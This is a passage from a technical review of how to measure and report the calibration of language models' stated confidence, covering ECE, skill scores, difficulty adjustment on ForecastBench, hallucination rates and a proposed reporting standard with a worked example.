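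The source of the confidence can therefore explain much of the difference between the studies. Ren and colleagues used the probability that a model assigns to its chosen option, which can vary from model to model, whereas chatbots asked to state their confidence as a number often give a high one regardless of the model. Yang and colleagues' data support this explanation. On FreshQA, the larger Qwen2.5 model had a lower ECE than the smaller one when both stated a number (42.3 against 53.3 points), but a higher one with self-consistency (29.9 against 24.4). The same was true of Llama 3.1. Ren and colleagues also correlated scores across many models on one dataset, while Yang and colleagues correlated differences within pairs.

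Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampled 50 answers to each question, and used the share of answers with the most common meaning as the confidence. Models without instruction training were well calibrated when they answered directly, and their calibration error had no correlation with accuracy. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, and in the settings where models were mostly overconfident, there was little correlation beyond what this limit produces.

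### Later evidence

No later study repeats either analysis exactly. The closest thing to a follow-up to *Safetywashing* is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which covers misaligned behaviour and jailbreaks but not calibration. It found that the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero among models from the same developer.

Several studies compare accuracy with ECE. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) tested four reasoning models on five datasets and found that each model's ECE tended to be higher on the datasets where its accuracy was lower. The correlation was −1 for a Gemini model and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the best calibrated of the four. The paper explains that if a model is always highly confident, its ECE falls as its accuracy rises, as in the constant-confidence formula. Five datasets per model are too few to estimate the correlation precisely,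 but its direction is clear.

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) found the opposite, an average correlation of +0.76 between accuracy and ECE. This is also consistent with the formula, because an underconfident model's error is $a - q$, which grows with accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and ECE is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and a correction that assumes one direction can make a comparison worse.

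When two models are about equally accurate, no correction is necessary. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) asked five models to forecast the outcomes of prediction market questions and found threefold differences in calibration between models with similar accuracy.

### Trusting the number or crediting self-knowledge

A user deciding whether to trust a stated confidence of 90% needs the model's calibration at its actual accuracy, on questions like the ones they will ask. Models A and B are equally good for this purpose, and reweighting either one only makes it look worse. But neither model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because each model gives all its answers the same confidence.

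Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, contrasts a model like A with one that is 80% accurate and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second model's ECE is 0.16, compared with 0 for the first, yet its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

AUROC measures this ability by comparing the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones. It depends only on the distribution of confidence within each group, so changing the proportion of right and wrong answers doesn't affect it. Both A and B have an AUROC of 0.5. Distribution alignment ranks B above A even though they are tied on calibration and self-knowledge.

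Measured this way, some of the advantage of larger models seems to be real. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. Larger models tended to have both a lower ECE and a higher AUROC when confidence came from a number the model stated or from the probabilities of the words in its answer. Exceptions included GPT-4.1, which was accurate but poorly calibrated. A wide range of question difficulty can also raise AUROC.

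Cacioli uses a measure from information theory instead, the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The ratio divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the uncertainty about correctness without it. It is 0 if confidence is constant and 1 if confidence reveals every error. For four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 on TriviaQA. The most accurate model, Gemma 2, had the lowest ratio, and the least accurate, a version of Llama 3 without instruction training, had the highest. On a second dataset, the ranking by ratio had no correlation with accuracy. The higher a model's ratio, the more accuracy it gained from skipping its least confident answers, although four models are too few to establish a rule.

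An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and this measure on TriviaQA. The relationship disappeared when Cacioli found that the automatic grader had marked many correct answers wrong because they were inside longer sentences. The grader missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Measures of self-knowledge depend on correct grading as much as calibration scores do.

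Measures of self-knowledge also can't be fully independent of skill. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that a model's ability at a task limits the information it has for judging its own answers. A stronger model may therefore have better self-knowledge because it is stronger, and removing every effect of accuracy from the score would also remove that advantage.

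A good calibration score at the model's own accuracy is still useful. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 83.8%, a mean confidence of 0.838 and an ECE of 0.027. On similar questions, users can treat its stated confidence as roughly the chance that its answer is correct. But these three figures don't show whether Claude was less confident in the 16% of its answers that were wrong.

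## Adjusting scores for different question sets

A model's calibration, measured at its own accuracy, applies only to the kinds of questions it answered. To compare models that answered different questions, an evaluator can divide each score by that of a reference forecast, reweight the questions so that every model is scored on the same mix, or estimate each question's difficulty and subtract it from the score.

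### Skill scores and the pooling trap

A skill score is the gain over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible gain, a definition that *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* sets out. A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, so for the Brier score this is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

The usual reference is a forecaster who always states the base rate $\bar o$ and therefore scores $\bar o(1-\bar o)$. A Brier score of 0.08 gives a skill of 0.11 if the base rate is 10%, but 0.68 if it is 50%.

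The formula can mislead when a test combines groups with different base rates. Suppose half the questions are math problems, of which a model gets 10% right, and half are trivia, of which it gets 90% right. Its confidence is 10% on every math problem and 90% on every trivia question, regardless of whether the answer is right. Its Brier score is 0.09 in each group, the same as the reference, so its skill is zero in both. If we pool the groups, the base rate is 0.5 and the reference scores 0.25, so the model's skill becomes 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

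Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated this with two simulated islands. Temperatures vary randomly around +α on one island and −α on the other, and the forecasts are random draws from the same distributions. The forecasts should show no skill at predicting whether temperatures will be above zero, but measured skill rose as the two averages moved apart. Averages of about ±1.28 standard deviations reproduce the example's 0.9 and 0.1. When α was very large, even poor forecasts looked nearly perfect, making it hard to tell good forecasters from mediocre ones.

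The 0.64 reflects a real ability, since the model is more confident on trivia than on math and is also more accurate on trivia. But that ability doesn't help a user who only asks math questions.

One remedy is to compute the reference score separately for each group and then average. In the example above, the reference score becomes 0.09 and the skill becomes zero. But groups with more uncertain outcomes still have more weight in the combined skill. For example, a forecaster might have no skill on events with a base rate of 1% and score half the reference score on equally many events with a base rate of 50%. The combined skill is then 1 − 0.135/0.260 = 0.48, although the average of the two skills is 0.25.

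Hamill and Juras therefore also suggest computing skill within each group and averaging the results. For 25 winters of US rain forecasts, a skill score for yes/no forecasts was 0.415 when they pooled all locations and about 0.28 when they averaged over six groups of locations with similar rain frequencies.

Small groups make this average unreliable. If the base rate comes from the same $n$ outcomes used to score the forecaster, the reference score is too low, averaging $1 - 1/n$ times its correct value. A forecaster who states the true rate therefore looks worse than the reference on average. With ten items and a true rate of 10%, no event occurs about 35% of the time, and the reference then scores 0 and the skill is undefined. Hamill and Juras recommend estimating base rates from separate data where possible and checking that the reference forecast gets a skill of zero.

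Dividing by a reference score can also reward dishonesty, which is why Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper. For a single event, a reference forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81 if the event occurs and 0.01 if it doesn't. Dividing by these scores makes the same squared error count 81 times as much when the event doesn't occur. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.5 therefore has an expected skill of −11.7 if they report 0.5 and +0.39 if they report 0.012.

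The incentive fades over many questions, because no single outcome changes the average reference score much. It returns when an evaluator averages skill scores over small groups. Subtracting the reference score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem, because the forecast does not affect the amount subtracted.

### Reweighting to a target mixture

Standardization divides the questions into strata, such as easy and hard, and averages the stratum scores with weights that are the same for every evaluation. If $S_g$ is the score in stratum $g$ and $t_g$ is that stratum's share of the target mixture, the standardized score is

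$$S = \sum_g t_g\,S_g$$

In the next table, each model's Brier score within each stratum is the same in both evaluations, but a different model scores better overall in each.

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| First evaluation, 80% easy | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Second evaluation, 30% easy | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Either evaluation, reweighted to 50% easy | 0.16 | 0.15 |

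With equal weights, model B scores better in both evaluations, but model A would score better with any target mixture of more than 60% easy questions. An evaluator who chooses the mixture after seeing the scores can determine which model wins, so it is better to declare the mixture beforehand and base it on the questions that users will ask.

The method assumes that "hard" means the same thing in both evaluations. If the hard questions in one evaluation were chosen because models failed them, no choice of weights makes the results comparable. The strata also can't depend on the model's answers, because weighting by correctness causes the distortions described in the previous section. If the strata are the outcomes of an event, the probabilities also need the Bayes correction.

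ECE must be recalculated from weighted items because it is not an average of scores for single items. Each item's weight is its stratum's target share divided by that stratum's share of the test, and the weighted items determine the accuracy, mean confidence and size of each bin. For the earlier model that always states 0.8, reweighting any mixed test to 50% hard questions gives an ECE of 0, while averaging the ECEs of the two strata gives 0.15. Standardization removes differences in question mix between tests, but errors can still cancel within the target mixture.

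Large weights make the result noisy. Suppose a test has 950 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and the target is half and half. Each easy question gets a weight of 0.53 and each hard one a weight of 10. If scores vary equally in both strata, the precision is that of an unweighted test with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 190$$

questions. The upward bias of ECE grows too. For a perfectly calibrated model with ten equal bins and confidences near 0.8, the expected ECE rises from 0.032 to about 0.073 if every bin has the same share of hard questions. Capping the weights at 4 would raise the effective number of questions to about 460, but hard questions would then have only 29% of the total weight, so the evaluator would be estimating the score for a different mixture.

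If a stratum has no questions, reweighting cannot make up for them. The evaluator can merge it with a similar stratum, assuming that the model does equally well on both, drop it and state that the target has changed, or report bounds on the full score. If the empty stratum makes up 10% of the target and the Brier score on the rest is 0.15, the full score lies between 0.135 and 0.235, which is often too wide to rank two models.

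### Estimating how hard each question was

Forecasting benchmarks rarely have good strata for difficulty, and new questions continually replace old ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 questions every two weeks about the probabilities of future events. It originally ranked them by plain Brier scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this stopped working once forecasters had answered different questions.

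Their solution relies partly on a standard statistical model called two-way fixed effects. It treats the Brier score of forecaster $f$ on question $q$ as a sum:

$$S_{fq} = a_f + \gamma_q + \varepsilon_{fq}$$

Here $a_f$ is lower for better forecasters, $\gamma_q$ is higher for harder questions, and $\varepsilon_{fq}$ is the residual. A forecaster's difficulty-adjusted score is the average of $S_{fq} - \gamma_q$ over the questions that forecaster answered.

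For example, forecaster X answers 100 easy questions with an average Brier score of 0.05 and 100 medium ones with 0.15. Forecaster Y answers the same medium questions with 0.12 and another 100 hard ones with 0.28. X has the better unadjusted average, 0.10 against 0.20. But only X answered the easy questions and only Y answered the hard ones, so the model can attribute any score on those questions to their difficulty. It can therefore compare the two forecasters only on the medium questions, and it puts Y ahead by 0.03.

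If a third forecaster shares questions with Y but not with X, the model compares X with the third by adding the difference between X and Y to the difference between Y and the third, so the errors in both carry over. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of GPT-4.5 with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, was indirect in this way. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they were linked only through intermediate models.

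Such a chain works only if each forecaster's lead is the same across all kinds of questions and over time. Language models tend to forecast worse as their training data age, so ForecastBench stops using them to estimate difficulty about a year after their training data end. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a similar rule for its AI leaderboard. That leaderboard calculates skill scores from differences in log score between pairs of models, with GPT-4o's skill score set to zero.

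Atanasov (2023) mentions other corrections, including z-scores and the more complex item response models, which come from educational testing. A z-score expresses a forecaster's result on a question relative to the average and spread of everyone's results. *An IRT forecasting model* (Budescu, Lewis and colleagues) applies an item response model to geopolitical forecasts. The model lets questions differ in how sharply they separate good forecasters from bad ones, so it does not assume that a good forecaster's lead is the same on every question.

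### What ForecastBench does now

Half the questions in each round come from data series, such as exchange rates, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On the main leaderboard, ForecastBench uses two-way fixed effects only for the data questions. For a market question, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code and data, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price $m_q$ on the day the forecasts were due:

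$$\gamma_q = (m_q - y_q)^2$$

A forecaster who submitted the market price would have an adjusted score of zero, and a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. On 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

The leaderboard adds the average difficulty of all market questions (0.0769 in August 2026) to this number, then converts the sum to a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as $(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier}}) \times 100$. The superforecasters' index was 80.3 in April and 75.6 in August. Both values come from the same forecasts on almost the same questions, but newer questions raised the average difficulty across all market questions. Index values from different dates are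 therefore not comparable.

Kučinskas and colleagues also described the index as strictly proper. A reader objected that on a single question it amounts to the absolute error, which rewards extreme forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake. The mistake doesn't affect rankings within each type of question, because the index always rises when the Brier score falls.

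The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. This is good evidence for adjusting, but real forecasters do not fit the additive model exactly. Dominus found that on questions where the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. A forecaster who happened to get questions that much harder would gain about 0.033 from the adjustment, nearly twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

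The actual distortion for the superforecasters seems much smaller. Their questions were harder than average for the market, which had a Brier score of 0.1003 on them and 0.0769 on all market questions. But strong forecasters' results relative to the market varied less with difficulty. When Dominus reweighted the questions by how uncertain the market was, the estimated effect of the question mix was only 0.0006.

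This matters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute says its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, makes the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Reweighting can't show whether market prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would allow a direct comparison.

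### When forecasters skip questions

Question effects correct for difficulty that all forecasters share, but not for differences in what each forecaster knows. Suppose everyone else averages 0.15 on every question, while one forecaster expects to score 0.05 on half of them and 0.25 on the other half. This forecaster gets an adjusted score of 0 by answering every question, but −0.10 by answering only the familiar half. All the questions are equally hard for the others, so the adjustment doesn't correct for this selection. The same thing happens when a language model declines questions on which it has low confidence.

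ForecastBench requires answers to 95% of the questions and fills in 0.5 for the rest. Forecasters could have answered 0.5 themselves, so skipping a question never gives a better expected Brier score than answering honestly. However, this method scores technical failures as if the forecaster had no information. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.10 that loses 5% of its answers to a software error would score 0.1075. The filled-in values also add confidences that the model did not produce, so an evaluator should report the share of missing answers and leave the filled-in values out when computing ECE.

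### Comparing answers to identical questions

If two forecasters answer all the same questions, the difficulty terms cancel:

$$(S_{Aq} - \gamma_q) - (S_{Bq} - \gamma_q) = S_{Aq} - S_{Bq}$$

*Beyond Brier* makes the same point about leaderboards, where subtracting a reference score for each question changes everyone's score but not the ranking. Using the same questions also reduces noise. If two models' scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8 across questions, comparing them on one shared set is as precise as comparing them on separate sets that are each five times as large.

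Dominus describes such a comparison between runs of ForecastBench's own models with and without a market price in the prompt. Including the price improved the Brier Index in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. Even so, the typical model given the price scored 68.1, while copying the price would have scored about 70.9.

The cancellation works for the Brier and log scores but not for ECE, because two models' predictions on the same questions fall into different bins and have different amounts of chance error, so each model's ECE still needs its own simulated baseline. Using the same questions also doesn't separate calibration from accuracy, since one model may get more of them right.

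A paired test can also have too few questions to reliably detect a difference in skill. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* found that with 100 questions, even a fairly large difference would be statistically significant less than half the time. Related questions, such as those about infection rates in several countries, provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions, and *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* proposes giving them less weight.

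Metaculus asks teams of professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Because both teams answer the same questions, neither gets an easier set, but the set can still contain more of the kinds of questions that one team is good at.

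The questions also change between seasons. The professionals' lead was 8.9 points in late 2024, when all the questions were yes/no, and 17.7 points in early 2025, when the set also included numerical and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus notes that the professionals tend to have a larger lead on those two types, so part of the increase may have come from including them.

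## Reporting calibration in safety evaluations

Safety evaluations use three kinds of probabilities: a model's stated confidence in a factual answer, a classifier's estimate of how likely a request is to be dangerous, and forecasts of risks and capabilities by people or models. The same formulas measure calibration in each case, but each requires different evidence to make the result useful.

| Probability | Outcome | Evidence needed |
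|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a factual answer | Whether the answer is right | A checked answer key, questions like those users ask, and the number of questions the model declined |
| Probability that content is dangerous | A reviewer's label | A sample of real traffic with known sampling rates, and the base rate |
| Forecast of a risk or capability | Whether the event happened by the deadline | Many resolved forecasts, with deadlines and resolution rules written beforehand |

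### What current reports contain

Benchmarks of factual confidence often name their metric and bins, as MSQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) do. HLE also publishes its prompt, its filter and each model's accuracy, which readers need to interpret its calibration error.

ConfidenceBench reports calibration well. ffrench-Constant and colleagues print the full prompt, which asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 25 means guessing among the four options. They also give reliability diagrams and Brier scores by type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's curve is nearly flat, which means its accuracy barely depended on its stated confidence. The paper's error bars show the standard deviation over three runs. This measures how much a model's results vary when it answers the same questions again, but not how much they would change with different questions, so it can't replace a confidence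 interval.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on 41 topics that the model answers without searching the web. Graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. The card's section on honesty doesn't report the model's stated confidence in its answers, so readers can't calculate a calibration error from it. Anthropic does give the number of items (904) and a 95% interval for another test in that section, which measures whether the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

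According to *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of 15 small open models, evaluators rarely report calibration and prompt sensitivity for the same models on the same examples.

The executive summary of Anthropic's card says that the classifier safeguards on Fable 5.1 cause fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch. It gives no rates, so readers can't work out from it how likely a flagged request is to be dangerous.

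OpenAI's reports describe the choice of items better, although they measure how often models produce disallowed content, not the calibration of a classifier. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI repeats its warning that it built its tests around cases its existing models handled badly. In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI adds a separate estimate based on requests that resemble real traffic. The hard cases help find failures, and the traffic sample shows how common they are. OpenAI also explains in the GPT-5.5 report that a low score in the hate category came from requests to translate hateful text, which don't violate its policies. Without this explanation, readers could mistake a grading problem for a fault in the model.

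Risk forecasts often use words instead of numbers. Anthropic, for example, now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", which nobody can score. Even a number would provide little evidence about calibration if it applied to a single event that may never happen. A developer could instead forecast many nearer-term events, such as whether outside testers will find a critical jailbreak within 90 days of each release. After several releases, readers could compare these forecasts with what happened.

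### Calibration error is not a hallucination rate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, rejects calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that hallucinates every answer has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence. Calibration error measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on the answers it gives, but not whether it should have given them. Whether the model should have answered matters most for users who ignore low-confidence warnings.

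The paper also argues that common benchmarks encourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular evaluations it reviews, including HLE, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

As a remedy, the paper proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

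$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point and a target of 0.9 gives 9 points. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. An evaluator can ask the same questions with several targets and check whether the model abstains when it should. The paper calls this behavioral calibration. It tests the decision to answer and doesn't require the model to state a probability.

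The net score on AA-Omniscience is equivalent to a target of 0.5, since a wrong answer cancels a right one. Very different models can get the same net score. A model with 70% right answers, 13% wrong answers and 17% abstentions scores 0.57, and so does one with 60% right, 3% wrong and 37% abstentions. On the questions it doesn't get right, the first model gives a wrong answer 43% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the second. In a real example reported in the news article *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which weighs correct answers against made-up ones, but 15th on how often models avoid giving a wrong answer to questions they don't get right.

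An evaluation of factual answers should report a calibration score, a hallucination rate, and the share of abstentions. The calibration score can't replace the hallucination rate, but it is still needed because the hallucination rate doesn't show whether users can trust a stated confidence of 90%.

### How the method of measuring confidence changes the result

Stated confidence, output probabilities and agreement among sampled answers can give very different calibration scores for the same model. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B judged whether one variable directly causes another. On one dataset, its ECE was 0.001 with stated confidence and 0.950 with output probabilities. An ECE that close to 1 means the scores were nearly the opposite of the outcomes, so they may not have represented the chance of a right answer at all.

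In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that the comparison can change even when the answers stay the same. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, using 734 to 1,155 questions for each of the 20 combinations. Each model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, stated confidence and grade fixed, and measured the probability the model assigned to its answer after different prompts. They averaged this over the answer's tokens so that long answers had no disadvantage.

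The table compares results when the model received only the question with results when it received the full prompt, which also included instructions to give a guess and a probability.

| Average over 20 combinations | Stated confidence | Word probability, question only | Word probability, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The average ECE of the word probabilities hardly changed between prompts, but only because errors in opposite directions were similar in size. The mean word probability rose from 0.149 with the question alone to 0.732 with the full prompt. It was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the question alone and above accuracy in all 20 with the full prompt. Within each combination, the difference in ECE between stated confidence and word probability changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its average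 original size (0.304). Which method had the lower ECE changed in eight of the 20 combinations, counting only those in which confidence intervals supported the result under both prompts.

Most of this change came from the wording of the instructions. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to give word probabilities a slightly higher average AUROC than stated confidence. Reports therefore need to include the full prompt. By comparison, replacing ten-bin ECE with other estimators changed the difference by at most 0.027 on average.

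The effect was much smaller when models chose from listed options, and the method with the better AUROC never changed in that format. Kim and Kang found the effect in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

Their main experiment held the prompt fixed, so it doesn't show how prompts affect stated confidence. The evidence on that is mixed. Changing the prompt greatly lowered o3's calibration error on easy math, as described earlier. But *I-CALM* (2026) found that rewording the prompt or changing the confidence scale barely changed GPT-4o mini's Brier score and ECE. The format of the prompt could also matter. The prompts in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) ask for the probability of a medical outcome and show 0.50 for both "yes" and "no" as an example, and a model might copy those numbers. Testing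 a second prompt on part of the question set is safer than assuming that the wording doesn't matter.

Stated confidence also changes when a model judges an answer someone else supplied. Kim and Kang gave models two correct forms of the same answer, and confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first alternative on its list. Confidence was only 0.056 higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones. An evaluator who uses a model to check other models' answers therefore needs to test the checking model's calibration on that task.

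Estimating a model's confidence by sampling introduces its own bias. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) group a model's answers by meaning and use the share of the most common answer as its confidence. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one will make up about 62% of ten samples on average, even though its true probability is 50%. Wang and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in another. They compared this corrected method with stated confidence on five commercial models and three question sets, and sampling gave a lower calibration error in most comparisons.

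### A reporting standard

The following standard brings together the precautions from this and earlier sections. The last column marks the entries that every calibration claim needs.

| What to report | Reason | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, full prompt and method of obtaining confidence | The same answers can get different confidences under another prompt | Yes |
| Source of the items, selection rules and base rate | Selecting questions that models fail can make a calibrated model look overconfident, and rare events make large errors look small | Yes |
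| Accuracy and mean confidence | They show the direction of the error and how much of a low score comes from high accuracy | Yes |
| Reliability diagram or table with counts | It shows where the errors are and how many items each point represents | Yes |
| Proper score with its parts | ECE can't distinguish an informative model from one that always states the base rate | No |
| Calibration measure with an interval and a perfect-calibration baseline | Chance alone raises ECE above zero | Yes |
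| Results by difficulty and class | Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the pooled score | One split |
| Declared deployment mixture | The pooled score applies to the test's mix of questions, not the users' | For claims about deployment |
| Settings fixed in advance | Evaluators could otherwise choose the bins, groups or exclusions that give the best result | No |
| Item-level data | Others can check the results and recalculate them for a different mix | No |

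Difficulty groups must not depend on the tested model's own answers. For a classifier, "class" means a category such as weapons or self-harm. Splitting the results by whether the content was actually dangerous makes even a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated, as shown in the section on base rates.

A recent training experiment gives another reason to report results by topic. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how consistently the model answered, which doesn't reveal mistakes the model repeats. A good score on familiar topics may therefore not carry over to new ones.

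Lane notes that a large enough test will always reject perfect calibration, so the standard calls for an interval and not just a significance test. The interval shows whether the error is large enough to matter.

### Lessons from clinical prediction

Medical researchers have had reporting guidance for prediction models since 2015. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) introduced the TRIPOD statement because overwhelming evidence showed that studies of these models were poorly reported. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guidance to cover both regression and machine learning.

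*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* summarizes the TRIPOD minimum for measuring performance: calibration as a graph and a number, discrimination (how well the model separates people who have the event from those who don't), and confidence intervals for both. It also recommends histograms of the model's scores for the two groups. The proposed standard has the same core requirements, and either resolution or AUROC can be used to measure discrimination.

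TRIPOD calls for the complete equation of a clinical model so that others can reproduce its predictions. Developers can't print an equation for a language model, so they need to report the exact version, the prompt and the item-level results instead. Clinical studies typically recruit patients from a defined population, but evaluators often write or select their questions, so they also need to describe the source of those questions in more detail.

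Guidance alone doesn't guarantee good reporting. *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome*, a systematic review, found that every study it included lacked transparency about how the researchers built their model, despite the TRIPOD reporting guideline. A standard for AI evaluations would probably work better if customers, regulators or journals rejected calibration claims that lack the minimum entries.

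### An example report

Suppose a developer tests an invented model on 1,000 questions and publishes only this sentence:

> Model X is well calibrated on chemical safety, with an expected calibration error of just 1.4%.

The full report could read as follows:

> Evaluators gave Model X (version 3) 1,000 four-option questions about laboratory chemical safety. Using the prompt in the appendix, they asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Chemists wrote the questions on topics drawn at random from safety manuals, and nobody removed questions because of how a model answered them. Before the test, other chemists classified 600 questions as routine and 400 as specialist. Model X answered every question. In a random sample of 500 requests from a pilot, 80% were specialist, so the evaluators also weighted the results to that mix. They published the groups, weights and measures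 before the test. Each stated confidence had its own bin. The published data file lists the group, confidence and result for each question.

| Stated confidence | All questions, right/total | Accuracy | Routine, right/total | Specialist, right/total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 48/100 | 0.48 | 26/40 | 22/60 |
| 0.60 | 88/150 | 0.59 | 44/60 | 44/90 |
| 0.70 | 138/200 | 0.69 | 82/100 | 56/100 |
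| 0.80 | 202/250 | 0.81 | 160/180 | 42/70 |
| 0.90 | 264/300 | 0.88 | 209/220 | 55/80 |

| | All questions | Routine | Specialist | Deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.740 | 0.868 | 0.548 | 0.612 |
| Mean confidence | 0.750 | 0.780 | 0.705 | 0.720 |
| Overconfidence | +0.010 | −0.088 | +0.158 | +0.108 |
| 95% interval for overconfidence | −0.02 to +0.04 | −0.11 to −0.06 | +0.11 to +0.21 | +0.07 to +0.15 |
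| ECE | 0.014 | 0.088 | 0.158 | 0.108 |
| Average ECE under perfect calibration | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| 95th percentile under perfect calibration | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.175 | 0.115 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Reliability | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty | 0.192 | 0.114 | 0.248 | 0.238 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

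Model X's calibration score of 1.4% is low only because its underconfidence on routine questions offsets its overconfidence on specialist ones. The score is correct, and it is below the average for a perfectly calibrated model, but when Model X states 90% confidence on a specialist question, it is wrong 31% of the time. Since most users ask specialist questions, the model would be about 11 points overconfident in deployment.

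On specialist questions, Model X has a Brier score of 0.264, which is worse than the 0.248 it would get by stating 55% confidence every time. Unless someone recalibrates them, its stated confidences are therefore worse than having no information about individual questions. The report also shows that 26% of all answers were wrong, which the calibration error doesn't measure.

The intervals are for overconfidence rather than ECE because ordinary bootstrap intervals for ECE are unreliable when ECE is near zero. In the last three columns, every bin is miscalibrated in the same direction, so ECE equals the size of the overconfidence.

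### Cost, confidential questions and rare dangers

Most of the entries take little work. Once the evaluators have recorded a confidence, a grade and a group for every question, a short program can calculate everything in the second table. Checking the answer key, classifying the questions and sampling real requests take much more work. Estimating confidence from repeated sampling takes more compute, since ten samples per question mean ten times as many answers. An evaluator with a small budget can test a second prompt on 200 questions and compare the two confidences for each.

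An evaluator can publish a useful report without disclosing the content of confidential questions. Given the deployment weights, readers can recalculate every figure in the second table from the counts in the first, because Model X outputs only five confidence values. For a model with many different values, the evaluator can publish the confidence, grade and group for each answer without the question. An independent auditor with access to the questions can check the grading and how the questions were selected.

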